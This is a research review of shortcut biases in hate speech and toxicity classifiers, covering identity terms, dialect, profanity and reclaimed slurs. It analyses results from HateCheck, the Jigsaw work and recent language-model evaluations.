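Users of different platforms attack different groups, so a classifier trained on posts from one site may mainly learn which groups its users attack. It can then use a group's name as a shortcut. Group names are harder to deal with than retweet marks or sports words because hate speech by definition targets a protected group, so a classifier can't ignore which group is targeted.

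### When a group's name is legitimate evidence

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines hate speech as an attack on a protected group, or on a person as a member of one. A post nearly always has to refer to the group to meet this definition, but the reference does not show whether the post is an attack.

Pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two can separate these conditions. HateCheck, a collection of short test sentences, contains many such pairs.

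| What changes | Example | Does the correct label change? |
|---|---|---|
| The attitude to the group | "I hate immigrants" / "I love immigrants" | Yes |
| One protected group for another | "I hate immigrants" / "I hate Muslims" | No |
| A protected group for an unprotected one | "Death to all immigrants" / "Death to all capitalists" | Yes |

Replacing immigrants with capitalists changes the label, so a classifier that took no notice of group names would get such pairs wrong.

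The spurious part of the link between group names and hate speech comes from differences in how often posts that name each protected group attack it. These rates depend on who wrote the posts and how researchers collected them. A classifier that has learned them will give the same harmless sentence a higher score when it names one group than when it names another. Swapping one protected group for another tests for this directly, because the correct label stays the same.

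### How one habit produces two kinds of error

A simple classifier might give each word a weight and flag any post whose weights total more than 1. If most posts that name group A in its training data are hateful, and group B hardly appears, it might learn weights of 1.1 for A's name, 0.2 for B's name and 0.7 for "hate".

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| "We are ..." | 1.1, flagged (wrong) | 0.2, not flagged |
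| "I hate ..." | 1.8, flagged | 0.9, not flagged (wrong) |

A classifier that uses identity terms as a shortcut flags a harmless sentence about group A, which people often attack, and misses a hateful one about group B, which is rare in its training data. Moving the threshold can't correct both errors, because the harmless sentence scores higher than the hateful one. Yet the classifier may do well on held-out posts from the same source, because they include few harmless posts about A and few posts of any kind about B.

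Because a neural network can do more than add up words, it can learn that a group's name matters only in combination with an attack. But it needs training examples where that distinction improves its predictions, such as harmless posts about the group. Datasets built by searching for abuse contain few such posts. Garg and colleagues point out the irony that searching for toxic posts about vulnerable communities can bias a classifier against those same communities.

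### An early demonstration on Wikipedia comments

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017) describes the problem in a classifier that Dixon, Li and colleagues built at Jigsaw, a Google unit. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. The classifier was a neural network trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Human raters had marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave the discussion.

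Toxicity is broader than hate speech and doesn't require a target group, so the link between identity terms and the label is more clearly spurious for toxicity than for hate speech. Dixon and colleagues traced this link to how often each term appeared in toxic comments.

| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Implied share of its comments that are toxic |
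|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

The last column follows from the other two, assuming that 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set. On these rounded figures, about 370 of the roughly 640 comments containing "gay" were toxic, so labelling every comment with that word as toxic would have been right more often than wrong. Other terms were so rare that the network had few examples to learn from. "Transgender", for instance, appeared in roughly 26 comments.

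To measure the bias, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]", and filled them with 51 identity terms. This gave them 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They then compared the false positive rate for each term t with the rate over all the sentences and added up the differences:

false positive equality difference = Σ_t |FPR − FPR_t|.

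The sum is zero if harmless sentences are equally likely to be flagged whichever term they contain. It was 74.13 for the original network. Each of the 51 terms can add at most 1, so the figure is presumably a total over the ten copies of the network that the team trained. That would make the average gap about 15 percentage points per term.

They then added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data. The passages, nearly all harmless, contained the terms most over-represented in toxic comments, and were meant to bring each term's toxic share into line with the dataset average. The sum fell to 52.94, or about 10 points per term. When they instead added 4,620 passages chosen at random, it was 77.72. This is good evidence that the imbalance had caused part of the bias, because adding the same amount of text without correcting the imbalance did not help.

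None of this was visible in the results on ordinary held-out comments. Dixon and colleagues scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC was 0.960 for the original network and 0.959 for the rebalanced one.

### HateCheck

HateCheck became the standard test of this kind for hate speech. Röttger and colleagues chose 29 abilities to test after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen of the tests use hateful sentences, and the other 11 use harmless sentences that resemble them. Five annotators checked every sentence, and the team kept the 3,728 for which at least four agreed with the intended label.

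Most of the sentences come from templates filled with the same seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The team tested the sentences on two BERT classifiers, one trained on tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues and the other on tweets from Founta and colleagues. They also tested two commercial products, Jigsaw's Perspective and SiftNinja, but SiftNinja flagged too little for its results to be useful for studying identity terms.

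The three remaining systems all detected open hatred but also tended to flag harmless mentions. The classifier trained on the Davidson tweets flagged 89% of sentences like "I hate [group]", but also 79% of neutral sentences like "We are a group of [group]" and 78% of positive ones like "I love [group]". The one trained on the Founta tweets flagged 41% of the neutral sentences and 47% of the positive ones. Perspective flagged only 16% of the neutral sentences, but 46% of the positive ones.

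Accuracy also varied between groups, even though the sentences differed only in the target group. The table shows the percentage of each group's 421 sentences that each system classified correctly.

| Group | BERT, Davidson tweets | BERT, Founta tweets | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9 | 52.3 | 80.5 |
| Trans people | 69.1 | 69.4 | 80.8 |
| Gay people | 73.9 | 74.3 | 80.8 |
| Black people | 69.8 | 72.2 | 80.5 |
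| Disabled people | 71.0 | 37.1 | 79.8 |
| Muslims | 72.2 | 73.6 | 79.6 |
| Immigrants | 70.5 | 58.9 | 80.5 |

Of the 421 sentences about women, 325 are hateful. The Davidson-trained classifier got only 147 of the 421 right, so it missed at least 178 of the hateful ones. The two BERT classifiers have the same design, but only the Founta-trained one did badly on sentences about disabled people, which suggests that these gaps come from the training tweets.

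Perspective's even scores are less reassuring than they look, because a program that flagged every sentence would score 77% for every group. Perspective came close to doing that on some of the tests, flagging 96% of harmless sentences such as "No [group] deserves to die". A system can treat all groups alike and still flag sentences because a group's name appears next to a violent word, regardless of what the sentences mean.

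HateCheck can reveal a weakness, but a good score doesn't show that a classifier will work well on real posts. Its sentences average fewer than nine words, and the tests leave out cases that depend on the surrounding conversation. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the approach to ten languages, with 27 tests in each except Mandarin, which has 25.

### The same sentence about seven groups

Prompted language models now do far better on these sentences, but some still treat one group differently. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran HateCheck on four models from Chinese developers in September 2026. The prompt asked each model to label a sentence as hateful or non-hateful, state its confidence and give a brief reason. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of hateful and harmless sentences labelled correctly) above 0.95.

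That score pools all the groups. To compare them, Wang and Song took the 421 templates that HateCheck fills with all seven groups, 325 hateful and 96 harmless. For each group g they calculated the within-template excess error:

Δ_g = (1/|T|) × Σ_t [ e_tg − (1/6) × Σ_h≠g e_th ].

Here T is the set of templates, and e_tg is 1 if the model mislabels the version of template t that names group g, and 0 otherwise. The inner sum runs over the other six groups. If a model misses a hateful sentence about women but catches the same sentence about the other six groups, that template adds 1 to the total for women. If the model misses all seven versions, the template adds nothing, because the sentence was hard regardless of the group named. If it misses only the version about immigrants, the template subtracts 1/6 from the total for women. Dividing the total by the number of templates gives the excess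 error rate, which Wang and Song calculated separately for hateful and harmless templates.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess misses for women (percentage points) | The same with a definition in the prompt | Missed templates with contrasting reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 9 of 16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 4 of 6 |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 22 of 30 |
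| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 | | 0 of 2 |

An excess of 8.3 points means about 27 more missed sentences out of 325. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.4 to 11.2 points for Hy4 and from 2.3 to 6.6 for DeepSeek, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap. Hy4 also missed more hateful sentences about immigrants, by 2.9 points. The overall scores do not reveal these gaps, since DeepSeek had the highest balanced accuracy but the second largest gap, while MiniMax had the lowest accuracy and no clear gap.

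#### The reasons the models gave

Wang and Song then compared the reasons a model gave when it missed one version of a sentence with those it gave when it caught other versions. Hy4 did not flag "I really can't stand women like you", which it described as "personal dislike toward a specific individual". It labelled the same sentence about trans people as hateful, on the grounds that the sentence expressed aversion to them as a group. When DeepSeek, GLM or Hy4 missed a sentence about women, between 56% and 73% of the reasons were that the sentence did not target a group or was a personal matter. That share was at most 7% for the versions about other groups that the models caught.

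The table's last column counts templates in which the model explained away the sentence about women and cited protected status for at least one other group. A program found these cases by searching for set phrases, so the counts are approximate.

GLM labelled "I really am just going to murder that woman" as a threat to one person and the version about a trans person as hate speech. One could defend this distinction, because "that woman" is an everyday way of referring to a person, whereas "that trans person" mentions a characteristic the speaker didn't need to mention, which suggests that the characteristic is behind the hostility. But this argument doesn't cover "Women are just so sickening", which Hy4 also missed, or "I have so much disdain for these women", which both Hy4 and DeepSeek missed. These sentences refer to women in the plural, and the first is about women in general.

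The models also applied the rule in their stated reasons inconsistently. All four labelled "She should be killed" as hateful, although HateCheck does not, because the sentence attacks an individual and not a protected group. GLM, however, labelled a threat against "that woman" as not hateful, giving as its reason that the target was an individual. The four models shared 26 errors, about ten times as many as would be expected if their errors were independent, and 24 of these involved abuse of individuals or unprotected targets. The stated reasons show that the models' criteria shift, but they aren't reliable evidence of what produced the labels.

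#### Adding a definition

The excess for women might arise because the prompt left hate speech undefined, so Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition to the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, and repeated the test. The excess fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points in Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 in DeepSeek, but remained clearly above zero in both. DeepSeek still did not flag the threat to murder "that woman", now on the grounds that the threat did not target her for being a member of a protected group.

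Wang and Song's claim that the definition left the gap intact is a little too strong. The reductions for DeepSeek and Hy4 were not statistically significant, but the interval for DeepSeek's change ran from a fall of 4.1 points to a rise of 0.5. The data are therefore compatible with the definition having no effect on DeepSeek's gap or with it removing most of that gap. For Hy4, even the most favourable end of the interval would leave more than half of the original gap.

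The definition had one clear effect, which was to raise Hy4's excess misses for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's stated reason for the misses was that immigrants weren't listed. However, Hy4 often failed to apply the definition to a group that it did include.

The evidence comes from four models, one basic prompt and artificial English sentences that have been public for years, so the models' training data may have included some of them. Wang and Song call the failure structural because it appears both in old BERT classifiers and in current language models. But MiniMax showed no clear gap, so the cause isn't common to all current language models.

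### False alarms and the make-up of the test

When Wang and Song held the templates fixed, most differences between groups in how often the four models flagged harmless sentences came close to zero. Before that, GLM seemed to have a serious problem with mentions of Black people, flagging 10.4% of the harmless sentences about them and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. On the 96 harmless templates shared by all seven groups, the excess shrank to 3.6 points.

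The larger gap was mostly an artefact of the test. Besides its shared templates, HateCheck has 132 that cover only some of the groups, and 81 of these contain reclaimed slurs. Eight of GLM's 13 false alarms about Black people were sentences of this type. The sentences about Black people were harder on average, so the comparison mixed the effect of the group with that of the sentence. A comparison between platforms can similarly mix the effect of the platform with that of how researchers collected the posts.

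Wang and Song also attribute the remaining 3.6 points to reclaimed slurs, but that can't be right, because the shared templates exclude them. The remainder is three or four sentences, with a confidence interval of 0.2 to 7.8 points. The study's 96 harmless templates are enough to rule out large differences in false alarms, but too few to rule out small ones.

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026), a replication study, seems to contradict this. It repeated HateBench, an earlier test of hate speech detectors on text that language models had written about 34 groups. It reports that Perspective correctly flagged 87 posts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508, a precision of 15%, compared with 77% over the whole collection. One of the harmless posts began "Gay people are awesome". All but one of the detectors had the same problem, and Becker and colleagues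 suggest that the detectors react to the word "gay" because people have so often used it as an insult online.

The two studies could differ for several reasons. Wang and Song tested language models that choose a label, while Perspective gives a score, and the user decides how high it must be before a post counts as hateful. The sentences in HateBench also vary between groups, because a language model prompted to write something positive or toxic about gay people produces different text than when prompted about Mormons. A gap between groups may therefore come from the text around the group's name.

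Becker and colleagues blame the thresholds. For each detector, they had chosen the threshold that gave the highest F1 over the whole collection, and the problem disappeared when they repeated the analysis on the original study's results. A badly placed threshold could expose a real bias if harmless posts about gay people tend to score just above it.

But no threshold can explain the numbers. Each language model produced at most 54 posts per group, so the original collection, with six models, has at most 324 posts about gay people, and the enlarged one, with nine, at most 486. Perspective's 595 flags exceed both limits, so the tally probably counts some posts more than once or includes posts about other groups. Perspective also did no worse on HateCheck's sentences about gay people than on the rest. The figures of 87 and 508 are therefore poor evidence of how strongly Perspective reacts to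 the word, and they don't outweigh the controlled comparison.

In the replication, Becker and colleagues also used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to label new posts, and checked the model against the human labels of the original collection. Its F1 score on hateful posts was 0.754 for posts about Asian people, 0.761 for posts about Black people and 0.959 for posts about Christians. The texts differed between groups here too, so the group's name may not be the cause. Still, a classifier trained on data labeled by a model could inherit errors that are more common for some groups than for others.

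### Training on hate against one group and testing on another

Swapping one group's name for another changes only the name, but people also use different accusations, stereotypes and insults against different groups, such as migrants and gay people. To measure how much of what a classifier learns carries over between groups, researchers train it on hate speech against one group and test it on hate speech against another.

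Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues (2023), in *PEACE*, did this while keeping the platform fixed. They used FRENK, a set of 10,034 English Facebook comments about migrants or LGBTQ people. One of their classifiers was HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on about 1.5 million messages from Reddit communities suspended for promoting hate. Another was PEACE, which the team designed to work on new platforms. The table shows their macro-F1.

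| Trained on | Tested on | HateBERT | PEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both subjects | Both subjects | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Migrants | LGBTQ people | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| LGBTQ people | Migrants | 0.66 | 0.72 |

HateBERT scored 4 points lower in one direction and 12 in the other. Changing the dataset usually lowered the score more. When trained on posts from another platform and tested on FRENK, HateBERT scored 0.71 with Gab, 0.60 with Wikipedia and 0.42 with Reddit. But those datasets also differ from FRENK in their labelling rules and targets, so the comparison doesn't show that platform matters more than target.

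The loss from changing the target is uncertain because Sheth and colleagues don't report how well a classifier does when they train and test it on comments about the same target. Comments about migrants may be harder to classify. Hateful comments in the LGBTQ set also mostly attack individuals, while those in the migrant set more often condemn the whole group, so the form of the attacks may explain part of the apparent effect of changing the target.

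Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) compared ten groups in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* and found much larger losses. They used four datasets covering news comments, Reddit, Twitter, Gab, YouTube and Stormfront. For each group, they took the same number of hateful posts from every dataset, so that no group was tied to a single source, and set the share of hateful posts at 30%. They then trained a classifier for each group using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and tested it on all ten groups.

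A classifier's F1 on the hateful class was often above 70 for the target group it was trained on and below 40 for another group. These figures aren't directly comparable with the FRENK results, which use macro-F1. That measure also includes performance on harmless posts, which are usually easier to classify.

The way Yoder and colleagues chose their harmless posts probably widened the gap. Annotators had linked these posts either to the same group as the hateful ones or to no group. In the set for women, for example, every hateful post targets women, while many of the harmless posts presumably don't mention them. The word "women" would then be a good predictor of the hate label in that set, but it wouldn't help a classifier recognise hatred of Muslims. This shortcut may partly explain both the high scores on a classifier's own group and the low scores on others.

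Even so, the classifiers seem to have learned more than names, because a classifier that relied only on the name of its own group would have failed about equally on every other group. They transferred best between groups in the same broad category, such as two religions or two ethnic groups, and sets that pooled all the groups in a category gave the same result. Transfer was worst from race or religion to gender and sexuality. It was better between race and religion, perhaps because people who attack Muslims or Jews often treat them as both a religious and an ethnic group.

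Yoder and colleagues also tested a claim from social theory that hate against groups with social power, such as men, white people and Christians, is a different kind of speech from hate against marginalised groups. Classifiers lost less performance when moved between these two kinds of hate than when moved between hate based on race, religion and gender. Removing hate against powerful groups from seven datasets improved results on two of them. Removing hate against other groups that appeared about as often also improved results on two. The wording of the posts therefore provides little reason to treat hate against powerful groups separately when training classifiers.

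The vocabulary helps explain the poor transfer. The most distinctive words in hate against Jews included "oven" and "gas", which refer to the Holocaust. Those in hate against Muslims and Arabs included "terrorist" and "bomb", and those in hate against LGBTQ people included "bathroom". *Hate Lingo* (2018), an analysis of hateful tweets, likewise found that the top words for different kinds of hate, such as attacks on ethnicity and on sexual orientation, hardly overlapped.

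A classifier trained without antisemitic posts may not recognize what a joke about ovens means. A poor transfer score can come from this kind of gap or from relying on a group's name as a shortcut. The identity swap isolates the shortcut because it changes only the group's name. It can't test whether a classifier recognizes the meaning of the joke about ovens, since no template that works for all seven groups could include it.

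## Writing style as a shortcut

A classifier that has learned to associate hate with a certain way of writing may miss an antisemitic joke about ovens because it contains no rude words, or flag a greeting between friends because it contains a word that would be an insult from a stranger. It can also learn to treat one prolific author's favourite phrases as a sign of hate, as happened with the Waseem dataset.

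Style is how someone writes a post, including swearing, dialect, grammar and irony, while content is what the post asserts. Rewriting a post in another style without changing its meaning helps to separate the two. If the correct label stays the same, the classifier's score should hardly change. In an example from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of African-American English understand the second sentence as harmless too.

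Slurs belong to both style and content. A slur is usually part of a post's content, because replacing it with the neutral name of the group removes contempt from the post. But when a Black speaker greets a friend with "Wussup, n*gga!", the word means about the same as "bro", so swapping the two changes only the style. Style and content are also hard to separate in sarcasm, because a reader has to recognise the style to know that the writer means the opposite of the literal words.

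### Profanity

Collecting tweets by keyword search contributes to the association between swearing and the label. Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, measured this association in three sets of tweets. They sorted the labels into abusive, offensive and normal, and searched the tweets for 1,532 slurs and 298 swear words. The Davidson tweets came from a search for slurs and from the accounts it found, while the Founta tweets came mostly from a random sample. The third set, AbuseEval, came from searches for phrases that are mostly inoffensive on their own, such as "she is" and "gun control". The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

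| Dataset | Tweets with a keyword | Abusive or offensive: with / without a keyword | Abusive only: with / without a keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | 15% | 72% / 26% | 37% / 18% |
| Davidson | 99% | 84% / 22% | 6% / 10% |
| Founta | 32% | 83% / 8% | 8% / 3% |

In the Davidson and Founta data, the abusive class contains only hate speech, which keywords predict poorly, even though they predict the broader category very well. Davidson tweets with a keyword were less often hateful than those without one, although only 220 tweets had none. Many studies merge hateful and offensive posts into one class, so swearing becomes a strong predictor of a label that people may read as "hate".

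When Yin and Zubiaga fine-tuned BERT on each dataset, it tended to flag harmless posts that contained keywords, usually as offensive rather than abusive. The classifier trained on the Davidson tweets made this mistake least often. Yin and Zubiaga attribute this partly to a weak link between keywords and labels in that dataset, which they measured with a chi-squared statistic. But that statistic is low largely because nearly all the tweets contain a keyword, and the percentages in the table show a strong link.

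A better explanation is that the classifier's training data contained many harmless uses of swear words. About 96% of the normal tweets in the Davidson data contain a keyword, compared with 8% in the Founta data and 6% in AbuseEval. The Davidson annotators were also told not to judge a tweet by its words alone. A dataset full of swear words can therefore teach a classifier to tolerate them, if it includes enough harmless uses and the annotators recognise those uses as harmless.

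### Dialect

Many African Americans, and some other people, write in African-American English (AAE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Some of its everyday words are on the lists researchers use to search for abuse. Two studies published in 2019 showed that classifiers flag AAE more often than standard English.

Sap and colleagues used an existing program, trained on 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data, to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in AAE. This estimate correlated at 0.42 with the "offensive" label in the Davidson data and at about 0.35 with the "abusive" label in the Founta data. The correlations with the hate label were much weaker, at −0.06 and 0.14 respectively. A neural network trained on each dataset made the following errors on held-out tweets.

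| Training data | Wrongly assigned label | False positive rate, AAE | False positive rate, white-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson | Hateful | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Founta | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The large gaps are in offensive and abusive language. The Davidson-trained network wrongly flagged white-aligned tweets as hate speech more often than AAE-aligned ones. How much the bias harms AAE speakers therefore depends on whether a platform acts on offensive language or only on hate speech.

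Sap and colleagues also ran the networks on 5.4 million tweets from survey participants who had reported their own race. The Davidson-trained network gave tweets by African Americans an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white participants. These tweets had no human labels, so the difference indicates bias only if neither group's tweets are more toxic on average, an assumption the researchers state.

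In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained simple word-based classifiers on five Twitter datasets. They ran them on tweets from users whose language strongly resembled that of Black or white neighbourhoods. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifiers assigned a negative label significantly more often to the Black-aligned tweets. The classifier trained on the Davidson data labelled 4.9% of these tweets hateful and 17.3% offensive, compared with 1.9% and 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets. Because the tweets had no human labels, some of the gap may reflect real differences in content.

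To check whether a few common words caused the gap, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing "n*gga", and then only tweets containing "b*tch". The classifiers trained on the Davidson and Founta data flagged nearly all of these tweets as hateful, offensive or abusive, whichever group's language they resembled. Some differences between the groups remained in which label the classifiers chose. The Founta-trained one called 7.4% of the black-aligned "b*tch" tweets hateful, against 2.7% of the white-aligned ones.

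The two words can't explain most of the original gap. The Davidson-trained classifier flagged 22.2% of black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned ones, but the words appeared in at most 4% of the former and at least 0.5% of the latter. Even if the classifier flagged every tweet containing either word, those tweets would account for only about a quarter of the difference. The rest must come from other words, harmless features of the dialect or real differences in abuse. The study did not examine what the classifiers had learned.

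Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, looked for the source of the bias in the Founta data. They used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, and found 30 topics in 75,023 tweets. The topic of casual cursing was strongly associated with both African American English (AAE) and the abusive label. A second topic, which mixed cursing with personal attacks and pornography, was also associated with abuse but became less common as the estimated probability of AAE rose. Most other topics had little connection with AAE or the abusive label.

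This suggests that much of the dialect bias in the Founta data comes from casual swearing. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, found that swear words affect how classifiers treat AAE. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, broadly confirmed this result, but the size of the effect depended on which words they substituted for the swear words.

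All these dialect estimates may exaggerate the correlation, because the program that detects AAE might rely on some of the same words that lead annotators to call a tweet abusive. Sap and colleagues' comparison by self-reported race avoids this problem, and it gives a smaller gap than their comparison by dialect.

#### How annotators contribute

Sap and colleagues also tested whether annotators judge a tweet differently when they think about who wrote it. They gave 1,351 tweets to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. One group saw only the tweet, another was told its likely dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. Workers judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings in the first group, 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third.

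The text of the tweets was the same for all three groups, so the information about the author must have caused the difference. But this doesn't prove that the lower figures are correct. About three quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that a wish not to seem prejudiced may have influenced the ratings. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), an overview of moderation research, describes a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

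#### More recent tests

The dialect penalty also appears in newer tools. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) compared six tools on text from Twitter, YouTube and spoken interviews. Most still showed bias against AAE expressions after the study controlled for grammar and meaning. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used BERT classifier. Its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for AAE as for standard English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. Such ratios can be large even when both scores are very low, and they don't show how many posts would score above a moderator's threshold.

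The evidence for large language models is less direct. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training to teach it which answers people prefer. They compared paired texts in African American Language and mainstream white English. The reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on the African American Language versions and often gave them lower scores. The study tested preferences rather than hate speech detection, but it shows that a dialect penalty can enter a language model's training even when two texts say nearly the same thing.

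### Reclaimed slurs and quoted hate

Training labels often fail to separate friendly uses of a reclaimed slur from hostile ones. Yin and Zubiaga found a tweet in the Founta data that used the n-word in a friendly way but was labelled hateful. Annotators of the Davidson data consistently labelled similar tweets offensive.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 annotators who were Black, LGBTQIA+ or women to judge 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word. The annotators said whether they would report each post as hate speech if its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and whether they would if the author did not. For the n-word and the f-word, but not the b-word, Perspective's scores were closer to the annotators' answers for authors outside the group.

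The annotators often disagreed, even though each belonged to the group the slur targets. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. Chance and colleagues conclude that hiring annotators from the group isn't enough to produce a single reliable label, because people's experiences of a slur differ.

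*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used the same posts to test whether four general language models, including GPT-4o, and four moderation systems could tell reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones. Agreement with the majority of annotators, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system were right more often than if they had always answered "reclaimed", and only when the prompt explained the difference between the two uses.

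All the systems did worst on the n-word and best on the b-word. Chance and Chang see this as a sign that the systems understand Black users' language least well. That may be true, but the annotators also agreed least on the n-word and most on the b-word, and a system can hardly match labels on which annotators barely agree. The annotators were also told to assume that the author belonged to the group, whereas the models' basic prompt only defined the task.

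WildGuard's result, one of the eight, is weak evidence about reclaimed slurs. This moderation system, designed for requests to chatbots, marked every reclaimed use as harmful. It has no category for derogatory language, so Chance and Chang counted its "harmful request" verdict as a judgment that the post was derogatory, although none of the posts was a request. The general models are also about two years old, so newer ones may do better.

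Adding a definition improved the scores of GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and two moderation systems but lowered those of Llama 3 and WildChat. When the researchers added a sentence for ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, saying that reclaimed language is allowed, its F1 for reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. They attribute this to a uniform drop in the scores it assigned, not to a better ability to tell reclaimed from derogatory uses. But the average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and only 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the model may have separated them slightly better.

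Posts that quote hate to condemn it cause a similar problem, because they contain the hateful statement word for word. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021), in *Implicitly Abusive Language*, read 50 random tweets that contained the clause "homosexuality is unnatural". In 38 of them (76%), the user was reporting the claim and clearly opposed it, so a classifier that flagged every tweet with this clause would have been wrong about at least those 38. Sometimes only an emoji or a word such as "lol" shows that the user rejects the claim.

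### Explicit and implicit hate

The overview *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* also describes a 2021 study of tweets by prominent American drag queens. A widely used toxicity scorer rated a significant number of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often use mock insults and reclaimed slurs among themselves, while white nationalists can promote racism in polite language.

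Researchers usually separate explicit from implicit abuse with a word list. When a post contains both a slur and a stereotype, a classifier can get the label right from the slur alone, so training on that post may do little to teach it the stereotype. The Davidson data do little to correct this, since only 22 of the 1,430 hateful tweets lack a keyword.

Including more examples of implicit abuse doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In AbuseEval, 74% of the abusive tweets lack a keyword, but so do about four times as many normal tweets, so the absence of a keyword is still evidence that a tweet is harmless. On all three datasets, Yin and Zubiaga's BERT classifier tended to label posts without keywords as normal, and it missed implicit abuse more often than it flagged harmless swearing.

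To find out what implicit abuse consists of, Wiegand and colleagues read 2,500 abusive posts that contained no word from their lexicon, 500 from each of five datasets. On average, 15.0% portrayed a group as criminals or evildoers, and 12.4% expressed other stereotypes. Jokes made up 8.7% and sarcasm 0.4%. Another 14.5% was explicit abuse that the lexicon had missed, so relying on word lists leads to overestimates of how much abuse is implicit. The researchers could not classify 23.9%, often because the post depended on a link or an image.

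A sentence can express a stereotype without a negative tone. "Jews are good at making money" sounds like praise but repeats a familiar stereotype, while the same sentence about women would not. Detecting such stereotypes requires information about which beliefs people hold about which group, and the style of a sentence provides little of it.

Adding implicit hate from a particular source to a dataset can also create a new style shortcut. SBIC, a collection of about 45,000 posts, includes many Reddit jokes that consist of a question and a short answer. More than 80% of the posts in this form are abusive, and jokes make up 41% of the implicit abuse that Wiegand and colleagues sampled from the collection. A classifier could detect many of these abusive jokes from their format alone. SBIC also contains long, grammatical posts from Stormfront, as well as tweets, which are much less often abusive,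 so a post's style can indicate its source and therefore its likely label.

*Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (Muhamad and Sari, 2026) reports results that fit this explanation. BERT trained on SBIC scored a macro-F1 of 83.7 on held-out posts, but only 59.7 and 60.3 on two other datasets. The format of the jokes may have contributed to the drop, but the datasets also differ in their labelling rules, and the merged hate label covers explicit and merely offensive posts as well as implicit ones.

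Muhamad and Sari then tried to make the classifier learn what a post implies. In some datasets, annotators have written out the implied meaning of each hateful post. During training, the model represents each text as a list of numbers, and texts that it treats as similar get similar lists. The researchers added a penalty to the usual training error:

max(0, d(post, implied statement) − d(post, harmless post) + α).

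Here d is the distance between two texts' representations, and α is a margin. The penalty is zero only when the hateful post is closer to its implied statement than to the harmless post by at least α. The harmless post is one whose representation is already close to the hateful post's, so shared vocabulary isn't enough to tell the two apart. For comparison, the researchers trained a second version that used a copy of the hateful post, with some words replaced by synonyms, instead of the implied statement. The table shows macro-F1 after training on IHC, a set of 18,666 tweets.

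| Model and training | Tested on IHC | Tested on SBIC | Tested on DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 77.7 | 56.9 | 53.3 |
| BERT, synonyms | 77.8 | 59.2 | 54.8 |
| BERT, implied statements | 78.3 | 61.4 | 59.2 |
| HateBERT, ordinary | 76.5 | 58.8 | 54.8 |
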